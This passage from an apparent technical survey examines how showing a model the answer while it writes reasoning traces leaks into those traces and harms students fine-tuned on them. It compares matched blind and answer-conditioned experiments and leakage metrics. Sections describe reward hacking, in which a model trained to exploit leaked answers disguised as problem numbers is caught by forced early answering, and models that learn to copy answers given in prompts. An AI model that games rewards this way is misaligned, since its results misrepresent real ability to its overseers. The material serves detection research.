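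Such cases are common in real data. On 935 math problems, Qwen3-8B had an answer-first rate of 47.4% when it could see the answer and 26.6% when it could not. More than half of the 47.4% therefore reflects how the model usually writes, and only the 20.8-point difference is evidence that the answer shaped the traces.

The two batches also have to cover the same problems. Lee and colleagues found that among problems whose answer-conditioned trace stated the answer early, 48.9% of the blind traces did too, compared with 6.0% for the remaining problems. If the control batch contained harder problems, almost any set of rewrites would look leaky by comparison.

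The exact cutoff matters less, since moving it from 20% to 10% or 30% of the trace changed the share of answer-conditioned traces that counted as stating the answer early by only about three points. A much tighter cutoff of 5% would separate the batches better, because 41.9% of the answer-conditioned traces stated the answer within that span, compared with 13.3% of the blind ones. Answer-conditioned traces tend to be shorter, but that doesn't explain the gap, because 42.0% of them stated the answer within the first 1,000 characters, compared with 12.2% of the blind traces.

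For code, the answer is a whole program, so Lee and colleagues searched the reasoning for verbatim fragments of the reference solution. They compared 379 pairs of traces for MBPP exercises.

| Fragment of the reference solution | Blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| In the first fifth of the reasoning | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Anywhere in the reasoning | 12.2% | 92.1% |

Some blind traces match because short programs for the same task often share a line. The second row shows that if a developer checked only the first fifth of each trace, 87% of the answer-conditioned traces would pass, although nearly all of them copy from the reference somewhere.

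Rates from different studies aren't comparable unless the search rules are the same. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, look mainly for statements that commit to an answer, such as "therefore" followed by the correct number. In nearly 50,000 correct traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, the median position of the first such statement was 0.866, compared with 0.587 for Lee's blind traces. The models and problems differ too, but a search that counts every mention of the answer will find earlier ones. The stricter rule also makes mistakes. On 100 sentences that Roytburg and colleagues labelled by hand, 92% of the sentences it flagged were real statements of the answer, and it found 74% of all such statements.

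A language-model judge can recognise an answer in a different form. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives a judge the correct answer and one hint, and asks whether the hint contains that answer or anything mathematically equivalent. It instructs the judge to accept methods, reformulations and partial set-ups. In the shop problem, such a judge might well accept "Split the bill into 30 dollars for notebooks and 24 dollars for pens", because the hint doesn't contain the number 6.

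### Lexical, trajectory and probabilistic anchoring

Peng and colleagues call the answer's influence on a trace anchoring, and measure it in three ways.

**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that appears in the trace. Take the content words of the answer that aren't already in the question. If *n*(*w*, *c*) is the number of times word *w* occurs in the trace and *n*(*w*, *a*) the number of times it occurs in the answer, then

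lexical anchoring = Σ idf(*w*) min[*n*(*w*, *c*), *n*(*w*, *a*)] / Σ idf(*w*) *n*(*w*, *a*).

The weight idf(*w*) is larger for rarer words. If an answer has three such words with weights 2, 3 and 5, and the trace contains the first and last, the score is 7/10. This measure suits long written replies, which have no single number to search for. A rewriter can lower the score just by paraphrasing.

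**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much the answer narrows the choice of each next token. The uncertainty of a model about its next token is the entropy,

*H* = −Σ P(*v*) log₂ P(*v*),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If *n* tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits. The measure compares the entropy with and without the answer in the prompt, and averages the difference over all *T* tokens of the trace:

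trajectory anchoring = (1/*T*) Σ [*H*(next token | *q*, *u*) − *H*(next token | *q*, *a*, *u*)],

where *u* is the trace up to that point. On-policy self-distillation compares the same two contexts, but there the difference is the training signal, while here it is a warning.

Take three positions in the repair that starts from the answer, with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Without the answer | With the answer | Difference |
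|---|---|---|---|
| The customer bought … | Eight numbers, equally likely: 3 bits | "6" for certain: 0 bits | 3 |
| The customer bought 6 … | "notebooks" or "pens": 1 bit | "notebooks" for certain: 0 bits | 1 |
| The customer bought 6 notebooks … | Four continuations: 2 bits | The same four: 2 bits | 0 |

The average is 4/3, or about 1.33 bits per token. In the honest repair, the 6 comes after "12 ÷ 2 =". A model can do that division without help, so the entropy at the 6 is near zero in both contexts and the token adds almost nothing to the score.

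The difference in entropy can miss a change in which continuation the model prefers. Suppose a model would continue with "So" 90% of the time and "Try" 10% of the time, and seeing the answer reverses these probabilities. The entropy is 0.47 bits either way, so the difference is zero. Peng and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which would be about 2.5 bits here. To save compute, they measured the entropies at only five points in each trace (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through). That should be enough to estimate the average over a large batch, but it gives only a rough picture of any one trace.

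**Probabilistic anchoring** runs in the opposite direction and measures how much the trace reveals about the answer. Let *B*(*a* | *q*) be −log₂ P(*a* | *q*) divided by the number of tokens in the answer, which is how surprising the answer is, in bits per token, to a model that has read the question. Then

probabilistic anchoring = [*B*(*a* | *q*) − *B*(*a* | *q*, *c*)] / *B*(*a* | *q*),

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits.

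### Why a predictable answer proves nothing

A valid derivation also makes its answer predictable. Before reading a trace for the shop problem, a model might assign equal probability to eight possible numbers of notebooks, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The honest repair and the repair made from the answer both end at 6 and remove all 3 bits, so both score 1. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) argues that in human-written reasoning, uncertainty about the answer should fall on average as the text goes on. If so, a low score in mathematics would be more worrying than a high one.

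A blind batch is still a useful reference for open-ended questions. Peng and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write traces for chatbot queries paired with finished replies. They multiplied all three scores by 100.

| Measure | Blind traces | Traces written with the reply in view (median of four prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| Trajectory | 2.3 | 33.1 |
| Probabilistic | 0.3 | 5.6 |

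The blind traces have such a low probabilistic score because a chatbot query has many acceptable replies, and a trace written from the query alone usually leads to a different one. On a mathematics problem, every correct trace leads to the same answer, so this gap should mostly disappear. Trajectory anchoring should carry over to mathematics better, since it depends on how the model reached each word.

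Peng and colleagues built artificial traces to test whether the measures capture different things. One type was a blind trace followed by a jumble of terms from the reply, which makes the reply easy to recover. Another was the opening of the reply with most content words replaced by placeholders, which makes each next token easy to predict for a model that has the reply. On a scale from 0 to 100, with Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the jumbled traces scored 100 for probabilistic anchoring and the placeholder traces scored 34.5. For trajectory anchoring, the placeholder traces scored 100 and the jumbled traces scored 69.8, so the two measures are distinct but far from independent.

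An earlier version of the trajectory measure shows why a blind comparison is needed. It scored only the shape of the uncertainty along a finished trace, on the theory that it would vary too little overall in rationalised text but jump abruptly in places. The score depended heavily on length (a rank correlation of 0.72 within each prompt type), and an apparent difference between two prompts vanished when Peng and colleagues calibrated it against blind traces, so they dropped this version. The current trajectory measure has almost no correlation with length, while the lexical and probabilistic measures have a weak positive correlation of about 0.2.

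They also asked two language models to rate how much each of 500 traces depended on the reply. Claude Opus 4.6 gave traces from a plain prompt an average of 3.56, and GPT-5.4 gave them 4.48. The two judges agreed on which two methods produced the least dependent traces, but disagreed on which method produced the most dependent ones. Such ratings are therefore better for spotting a clear improvement than for measuring how much leakage there is.

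### Asking for the answer before the trace ends

Cutting a trace short makes it easier to find where a leak occurs. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed this test to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole, such as a correct answer disguised as a problem number. They cut a trace at several points, force the model to answer immediately, and plot its success rate against the fraction of the trace it has seen. The score is the area under this curve.

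Suppose a reader of the shop problem answers after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a trace. With the honest repair, the reader might succeed only at the end, for an area of 0.125. If the trace opens with the 6 notebooks, the reader succeeds from 25% onwards and the area is 0.875. The area would also be 0.875 if the trace opened by splitting the bill into 30 and 24 dollars, because the reader would only have to divide 30 by 5. The test therefore catches a leak that a search for the number 6 would miss.

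Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this method on a 3-billion-parameter model that they had trained to exploit leaked answers in mathematics. The method identified the exploiting responses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) near the maximum of 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full traces levelled off near 0.7. They set the threshold at the model's average area before it learned to cheat. For rewritten traces, the threshold would come from the blind batch, and the reader's prompt would also have to omit the answer, because the reader could otherwise copy it.

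How much this check adds to a text search depends on the task. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut ordinary traces into ten parts and gave weaker models longer and longer openings, forcing them to answer after each one. On AIME problems, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, so the two checks nearly always agreed. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% came earlier, largely because the models could often answer without the trace, in which case their answers can't show where the trace reveals the answer.

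The reader also has to answer at once. When Cheng and colleagues let it continue reasoning on AIME, 88.1% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, because a partial derivation helps the reader finish the problem. All of these were ordinary traces. In a batch of rewrites for AIME-style problems, forced answers that are correct before the trace states the answer should be rare, so they are worth inspecting by hand.

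Another kind of test corrupts individual steps and checks whether a reader's accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that when traces end with an explicit answer line, such tests mostly detect where the answer is written rather than which steps it depends on. Anyone using them to look for rationalisation should remove that line first.

### The same problem in research on explanations

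Researchers studying explanations ran into this problem before anyone trained models on long reasoning traces. They wanted to score a written rationale by how well it helps an observer predict a model's output, or label. But a rationale that only states the label would score well without explaining anything.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first measure how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy over the question alone. They then sort the explanations into two groups by whether the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone. The final score gives the average improvement in each group equal weight. Suppose 80 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 35 points, while 20 don't leak and lower it by 5. The adjusted score is (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points, compared with 27 for an average over all 100.

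Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another by this test, so Hase and colleagues didn't regard a leak as a fault in itself. But the high rates make the score fragile, because it gives half its weight to the few explanations that don't leak. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats the criticism that widespread leakage can overwhelm the averaging.

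*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each rationale with an empty one that just joins the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A rationale should earn credit only for information beyond that sentence. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also trains the observer to ignore leaks. A small model predicts the label from the rationale alone, and the words it relies on most are the suspected leaks. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible label. The observer then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on the parts that change.

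Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. A good score should barely change when someone adds "The answer is True" to a useful rationale.

| Rationale | RORA | REV | Leakage-adjusted simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | Undefined |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | Undefined |
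| Question and answer joined | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |

The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column. Of the three, only RORA ranks both sets of facts above the empty rationales. The adjusted score is undefined when every rationale leaks, because one of its groups is then empty.

These scores measure whether an explanation informs a reader. A training trace has to be one the student could have written from the question, and these two standards can conflict. Hase and colleagues found models that explained a given answer scored higher than models that explained first and answered afterwards.

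### Predicting the damage before training

A leakage measure is most useful if it predicts what training will do. Lee and colleagues tested this for eight reasoning models from four families. Each model wrote blind and answer-conditioned traces for the same problems and was then trained separately on each set. The researchers used the difference between the two sets' answer-first rates to predict the leakage penalty, which is the accuracy after blind training minus the accuracy after answer-conditioned training. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

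| Model | Difference in answer-first rate, in points | Leakage penalty, in points | Penalty predicted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 | |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
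| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 | |

The correlation is 0.96. The best-fit line through the eight points has a slope of about 1.06, so each extra point of difference goes with roughly one point of lost accuracy.

Lee and colleagues predicted the penalties for four of the models before they evaluated the trained versions. All four penalties were higher than predicted, but within the predicted margin of about 9 points either way. The largest miss, for Qwen3-1.7B, shrank from 5.4 points to 0.4 when they repeated the training with four times as much data.

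With eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. More accurate models also tended to have larger penalties (a correlation of 0.76), so the answer-first rate might have just reflected general ability. But its correlation with the penalty was still 0.91 after adjusting for original accuracy. When Lee and colleagues left out a model family and predicted its penalties from the other three families, the average error was 2.9 points.

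The line may not hold when the prompt changes. One prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to derive the answer first reduced the difference to 9.4 points. The line gives a penalty of about 9 for that difference, but the measured penalty was 4.3. The difference is therefore more reliable for choosing between models under one prompt than for comparing prompts.

Lee and colleagues also tried a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, but discarded it. It had the largest difference, 45.5 points, and a predicted penalty of 47.4. Both trained versions scored below 5% because they fell into endless loops, and they gave a final answer in the required format for only 3 and 31 of the 500 problems. Leaving the model out was reasonable, because the gap between two broken versions doesn't measure leakage. But leaving it out means the relationship is untested for differences above 27 points, where a developer would have most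 reason to worry.

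## How much of the training gain survives when leakage is controlled

Lee and colleagues measured the leakage penalties in the previous section by training pairs of students that differed only in whether the model that wrote their traces had the answer in its prompt. Most studies of rewritten traces also change the problems, the writer or the amount of data, so they can't isolate the effect of leakage.

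### One generator and two prompts

In the main version of the experiment, Qwen3-8B writes the traces and then learns from them.

1. The model writes two traces for each training problem from the question alone.
2. It writes two more with the correct answer in the prompt, which asks for reasoning that arrives at that answer.
3. A correctness filter removes the wrong traces, and Lee and colleagues keep the first correct one of each kind.
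4. They drop every problem that lacks either kind. This leaves 935 problems, each with one blind trace and one answer-conditioned trace.
5. They fine-tune one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind traces (the blind student) and another on the answer-conditioned traces (the leaked student), with the same settings.
6. Both students take the same tests without seeing any answers.

Training is short. Each student goes through its traces once, in batches of 48, so its weights change only about 20 times.

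Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training. Over three runs, the blind student averaged 95.1% and the leaked student 78.9%, a gap of 16.2 points. The gap was 15.6, 16.4 and 16.6 points in the individual runs, so random variation between runs explains very little of it. In one run, the blind student solved 86 problems that the leaked student missed, and the leaked student solved 8 that the blind student missed.

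This model had no training gain to preserve. Training on its own blind traces left its performance unchanged, while it lost an ability it already had when trained on its answer-conditioned traces.

### The loss by subject and difficulty

Lee and colleagues gave the same two students several other tests, and repeated the whole experiment on code, using the 379 pairs of MBPP traces described earlier. All figures are averages over three runs, with penalties calculated before rounding.

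| Test | Blind student | Leaked student | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, level 1 (easiest) | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 98.1% | 84.1% | 14.1 |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 98.4% | 83.5% | 14.9 |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 95.6% | 74.2% | 21.4 |
| MATH-500, level 5 (hardest) | 89.8% | 70.9% | 18.9 |
| Minerva, university science and mathematics | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
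| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MBPP+, short programs | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+, short programs | 72.8% | 63.6% | 9.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |

The penalty in points mostly grows with difficulty. It is smaller on Minerva than on MATH-500, even though Minerva's problems are harder, because the blind student solves fewer than half of them and its score has less room to fall. As a share of the blind student's score, the penalty is 5% on GSM8K, 17% on MATH-500, 21% on Minerva and 38% on AIME. The AIME figure comes from only 60 problems, but the penalty there was at least 26 points in every run.

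The evidence for code is weaker. The MBPP+ penalty varied from 5.3 to 11.9 points across the three runs, and the HumanEval+ penalty was only 1.6 times its standard error.

The students in the multiple-choice rows had trained on mathematics, so those rows show only that the damage didn't spread to multiple-choice questions. A developer can't conclude from them that it is safe to put the answer in the prompt when writing traces for such questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that there was no loss because choosing an option needs little derivation, but that may depend on how the test is run. Their untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, whereas Peng and colleagues measured 58.1% for the same model in thinking mode, and 49.5% after training it on answer-conditioned traces. Peng and colleagues had no blind student to compare with on this test, but the drop is a reason not to assume that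 multiple-choice science questions are unaffected.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

Answer-conditioned traces are shorter than blind ones, with a median of about 18,200 characters compared with 24,700, so the student trained on the shorter traces might have learned to reason too briefly. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned partner, kept the correct final answer, and trained a third student, which scored 95.0% on MATH-500. The same control for code scored 70.7% on MBPP+, compared with 70.8% for uncut blind traces and 59.2% for answer-conditioned ones.

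The number of tokens is therefore not the cause. But a long trace still has hesitations and false starts after its end is cut off, so the control doesn't test whether a terse reasoning style does harm.

The lengths reverse at test time, when the leaked student wrote about 17,900 characters per problem and the blind student about 13,900. The leaked student also failed to produce a usable answer on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. Because it was trained on traces written toward a known answer, it tends to write at length when it doesn't have one.

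Wrong answers account for more of the loss than unfinished ones. In the run described above, the leaked student solved 78 fewer problems. Problems that both students finished account for 44 of that gap, and problems that at least one student didn't finish account for the other 34. Both faults were worse with Qwen3-4B. Its leaked student scored 21.1 points lower on the problems that both students finished, and gave no usable answer on 12.6% of the test, compared with 1.8%. A larger token limit doesn't remove the penalty. For Qwen3-8B, the penalty was greatest with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but it was still about 16 points at 32,768.

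The leaked student also learned to state an answer early, even though it no longer had access to one. On 390 problems that both students solved, it gave its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 45.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the blind student. The leaked student stated its answer early more often when it was wrong (74% of responses) than when it was right (45%).

Some of this difference comes from length, because a fifth of a longer response covers more text. When Lee and colleagues instead counted answers within a fixed number of characters, the gap between the students shrank to between 2 and 4 points on problems of matched difficulty. The change in habit is real but may be modest, and it is unlikely to account for the whole penalty.

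### Models with room to improve

Qwen3-8B already scored close to the maximum on MATH-500, so training could lower its score but not raise it much. The results from the other seven models are more informative.

| Model | Before training | Blind student | Leaked student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% |
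| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% |

Five models started above 92%. For them, blind training changed little, while answer-conditioned training cost between 12 and 33 points.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the only model that improved when trained on answer-conditioned traces. It gained 2.8 points from them, a little over a quarter of the 10.1 points it gained from blind traces. A developer who tried only the answer-conditioned traces might well have concluded that the method worked. The larger model in the same family gained 4.0 points from blind traces and lost 4.8 from answer-conditioned ones.

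The Llama-based model lost at least 12 points whether or not the traces were blind. Its small leakage penalty of 1.2 points is therefore not very reassuring, since something else in the training did far more harm. The result also shows that training on blind traces can still do harm.

The quarter of the gain that survives is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 92.2% on MATH-500 before any training, 12.6 points higher than Lee's figure for the same model, but the two teams used different prompts and token limits. Much of the room for improvement in Lee's test may have come from its setup, in which case blind training partly taught the model to finish in the expected form. The 7.3-point penalty is more certain, because both students were given the same test and the gap was positive in all three runs (5.0, 9.0 and 7.8 points).

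None of the eight models has more than 14 billion parameters, and six of the eight rows come from a single run. Lee and colleagues also used only one training recipe, and their prompt for writing the answer-conditioned traces told the model to reason towards the answer, which does more harm than milder wording. Nobody has run the same comparison on a model as large as those leading companies deploy, or with hundreds of thousands of traces.

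### Problems the model can't solve blind

The matched design compares two traces for the same problem, so Lee and colleagues had to use problems that Qwen3-8B had solved without the answer. A developer who already has a correct blind trace doesn't need an answer-conditioned one. Developers usually show the answer to get traces for the problems the model didn't solve without it, and the main experiment excludes all of these.

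This could bias the result in either direction. The extra problems may teach the student something new, making even flawed traces useful. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to derive the answer it has been shown, so its traces for these problems may contain more rationalisation than the ones in the experiment.

A second experiment follows STaR more closely. Lee and colleagues trained one student on all of Qwen3-8B's correct blind traces and another on the same traces plus answer-conditioned traces for the problems the model had failed. These problems made up 45.8% of the combined set. Adding them lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%.

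The main experiment suggests that the cost should have been higher. There, a set made up entirely of answer-conditioned traces cost 16.2 points. If the damage were proportional to their share of the data, the expected loss would be

0.458 × 16.2 ≈ 7.4 points.

The actual loss was 3.4 points smaller. Lee and colleagues think this is plausibly because the rescued problems also taught the student something new, which was the original reason for rescuing them.

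That explanation probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If the new problems added 3.4 points, good traces for them should have raised the student's accuracy from 95.2% to about 98.6%, removing roughly 70% of its remaining errors. Such a large gain seems unlikely, because training on its own blind traces had not improved this model. More likely, the damage isn't proportional to the share of bad traces. A student may still reason mostly as it did before if more than half of its examples contain ordinary derivations.

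One could distinguish between these explanations by replacing 45.8% of the blind traces with answer-conditioned traces for the same problems. That set would contain no new problems, so a loss of about 4 points would mean that dilution explains the result, while a loss of about 7 would mean that the new problems had helped.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shows a similar pattern. Rescued problems made up 27.6% of its combined set and its penalty was 7.3 points, so the predicted loss was 2.0 points. The actual loss was 1.5 points, from 92.2% to 90.7%, averaged over two runs. Both students still scored far above the 79.6% that Lee and colleagues had measured for the untrained model, so the harm would have gone unnoticed without the blind comparison.

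MATH-500 is also a poor benchmark for measuring the benefits of rescue. The rescued problems are the ones the model found hard, so any skill they teach should show up most clearly on AIME, but Lee and colleagues report this test only on MATH-500. Their result shows that rescue has a downside for a strong model and leaves open whether any gains on harder problems outweigh it.

### Traces without doubt

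Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison with a prompt that revealed much more. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write 800 correct responses from the question alone, and another 800 with a complete solution, including its reasoning trace, in the prompt. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set.

| Test | Before training | After 800 unguided responses | After 800 guided responses |
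|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the guided student ended 25.4 points below the unguided one on MATH-500, while Lee found a penalty of 7.3 points for the same model. Kim's prompt included a whole derivation instead of a final answer, which probably explains much of the difference. The guided responses also averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the unguided ones, and the experiment had no length-matched control.

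They attribute this to the model expressing less doubt. When the model was given the full solution, it used 8.8 doubt words per response, down from 182.5. Responses also became seven times shorter, so the drop per thousand tokens was smaller, from about 14 to about 5.

One of their examples asks for the number of ways to place eight rooks on a 9 × 9 board so that none attacks another and all stand on squares of the same colour. The solution depends on noticing that the squares of each colour split into two separate blocks of rows and columns. The unguided response discusses inclusion–exclusion and recursion, and expresses doubt about several ideas, before it reaches the split, while the guided response goes almost straight to it. Both reach 40,320, but only the unguided response shows what a solver might try before knowing about the split.

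The guided responses lack doubt because the model had seen the solution, so this experiment can't show whether the missing doubt or the leaked solution did the harm. The same team (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They gave five models the question alone, so no answer leaked, and told them to proceed without expressing uncertainty or doubt. They then fine-tuned each model on its own traces for 800 problems it had solved under this instruction.

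| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after training on traces without doubt | Problems lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |

The first three models lost so few problems that chance could explain the drops, but the two reasoning models' losses are harder to explain that way. The table doesn't include a student trained on 800 ordinary traces for comparison. The earlier experiment provides one for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose AIME 2024 score fell by less than four points after training on unguided responses.

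This result complicates the idea of a leakage penalty, because a trace can harm a student merely by containing no hesitation, even if its author never saw the answer. Showing the author the answer can produce such traces, but so could tidying up traces written without it. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, removing doubt lowered the AIME 2024 score by 20 points, and showing the full solution lowered it by about 35. The two experiments differ too much for the gap to measure leakage alone, but they suggest that lost doubt could cause much of the harm.

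Other experiments in the companion study support the view that these words help models solve problems. When the researchers blocked nine doubt words in two larger DeepSeek models, accuracy fell by around 10%, even though the models sometimes found other ways to express doubt. The researchers also cut off failed attempts by two Qwen base models at various points and let the models continue. Inserting a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" at the cut, with no hint about what was wrong, corrected around 15% of the failures. When the cut came late in the attempt, continuing without the phrase corrected almost none.

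Across four reasoning models, only about 24% of the corrections that began with an unprompted doubt came when the reasoning had actually gone wrong. A rewriter that can see the answer could easily cut these passages, because about three in four seem unnecessary. But the model solving the problem can't tell in advance which ones it will need.

A lack of expressed doubt probably doesn't fully explain Lee and colleagues' result. They found that within an answer-conditioned set, the traces that state the answer early cause most of the harm, which suggests that stating the answer early is itself a cause. They didn't measure how often each kind of trace expresses doubt. Counting doubt words in their 935 pairs would be easy and would show how much the two explanations overlap.

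### Evidence from less controlled comparisons

No one seems to have independently repeated the matched experiment yet. Several other studies compare answer-informed training with an alternative, but each also changes something besides whether the answer is visible.

Peng and colleagues come closest to a confirmation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chatbot queries with traces that a larger model had written with the finished reply in its prompt. The student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3%, and that of Qwen3-32B fell from 73.3% to 56.7%. One would expect leakage to lower scores, but the training data contained little that resembled competition mathematics, and no student was trained on traces that the same larger model had written without seeing the reply. Their best method for weakening the reply's influence raised the smaller model's score only to 44.2%, so either a good deal of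 leakage remained or much of the fall had another cause.

A smaller test with 16,000 queries did include blind traces. It used ArenaHard, in which a language model grades replies to demanding chatbot requests. Training on blind traces led to a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for traces written with the reply in view. With a different model as teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. The replies differed as well as the traces, so the traces may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap of one or two points is plausible for open-ended requests, where a student can write a good reply that differs from the intended one.

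*TraceForge* (2026) takes a teacher's answers and has a generator and a critic from the student's own model family write new reasoning for them. With the questions and answers held fixed, these traces taught the student better than the teacher's own reasoning did. This is evidence that a familiar style can matter more than how the trace was produced. It doesn't show that seeing the answer was harmless, because the comparison has no traces that the same generator wrote without seeing the answer. Accuracy on HumanEval+ with the teacher's reasoning also ranged from 33.5% to 66.5% across five checkpoints, so a comparison at any single checkpoint could mislead. The gains from rewriting in multi-hop question answering don't settle whether seeing the answer was harmless either, because both the writers and the questions differed there.

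### Weak models and reinforcement learning

The best evidence in favour of showing the answer comes from reinforcement learning on problems that a model almost never solves. In *QuestA* (2025), one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on hard mathematics problems with part of the solution in the prompt, while another trained on the same problems without it. The copy trained with hints did better on tests without hints. The suggested reason is that, without hints, the model doesn't learn the hardest problems and its training concentrates on those that have become easier. This supports helping a model with problems it fails, though part of a solution, unlike a bare answer, gives the model something to build on.

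In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model the question and the correct answer and had it write an explanation. Training combines ordinary GRPO, on attempts the model makes without the answer, with fine-tuning on the explanation. The fine-tuning still provides a training signal when every attempt fails. They compared this method with plain GRPO and with a version that used human-written solutions instead of the explanations.

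| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH level 4 | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, 128 attempts per problem | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with human-written solutions, 4 attempts | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with answer-conditioned explanations, 4 attempts | 76% | 23% |

A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The gain on level 5 is large, and the untrained model didn't match it even with 32 times as many attempts. So text written with the answer in view can help a weak model learn to solve problems it rarely solved before.

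This is consistent with Lee's result, because the two experiments compare against different alternatives. On most problems in Lee's experiment, the student lost a strong ability it already had. Zhou's model had little to lose on level 5, and no version of it was trained on correct blind traces of the same problems. Such traces would have been scarce and taken a lot of compute to collect, since 128 attempts solved only 9% of the problems. The reinforcement learning may also have repaired some of the damage, because it rewarded the model only for answers it found without help. Lee and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning, so it isn't known how much of their penalty would remain after reinforcement learning.

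Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for explanations. Let *X* be the chance that the model reaches the right answer after a given trace. If a trace comes from the question alone, the average of *X* is E[*X*]. If it comes from the distribution of traces given the correct answer, they show by Bayes' rule that the average is

E[*X*²] / E[*X*],

which is never smaller than E[*X*]. Suppose that a tenth of a model's traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest lead there 10% of the time. A blind trace then succeeds 18% of the time on average. Given the correct answer, the two kinds of trace become equally likely, and the average rises to 50%.

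The arithmetic is right, but it describes the posterior, and prompting a model with the answer doesn't sample from the posterior. Correct blind traces do come from it, so the argument supports filtering better than it supports showing the answer. A high *X* doesn't prove quality either, because leakage could raise it, just as it could raise REDIST's selection score.

The gain also depends on whether the model can see the answer during the attempts that are rewarded. In *ExPO*, it cannot. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the answer was in the prompt during rewarded attempts, the model often learned to copy it without any reasoning, and its performance on new problems suffered severely. In the same set-up, abstract hints about the method worked best, followed closely by partial solutions. Explanations of why the answer was correct helped less, partly because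 many of them revealed the answer.

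## Prompts, outlines and filters that reduce leakage

Sometimes a developer has no correct trace for a problem that was written without seeing the answer, or has inherited traces that a model wrote while it could see the answers. If the developer can still generate traces, a different prompt may reduce the leakage. Otherwise, they can edit or filter the traces they have.

### Changing the instruction but not the answer

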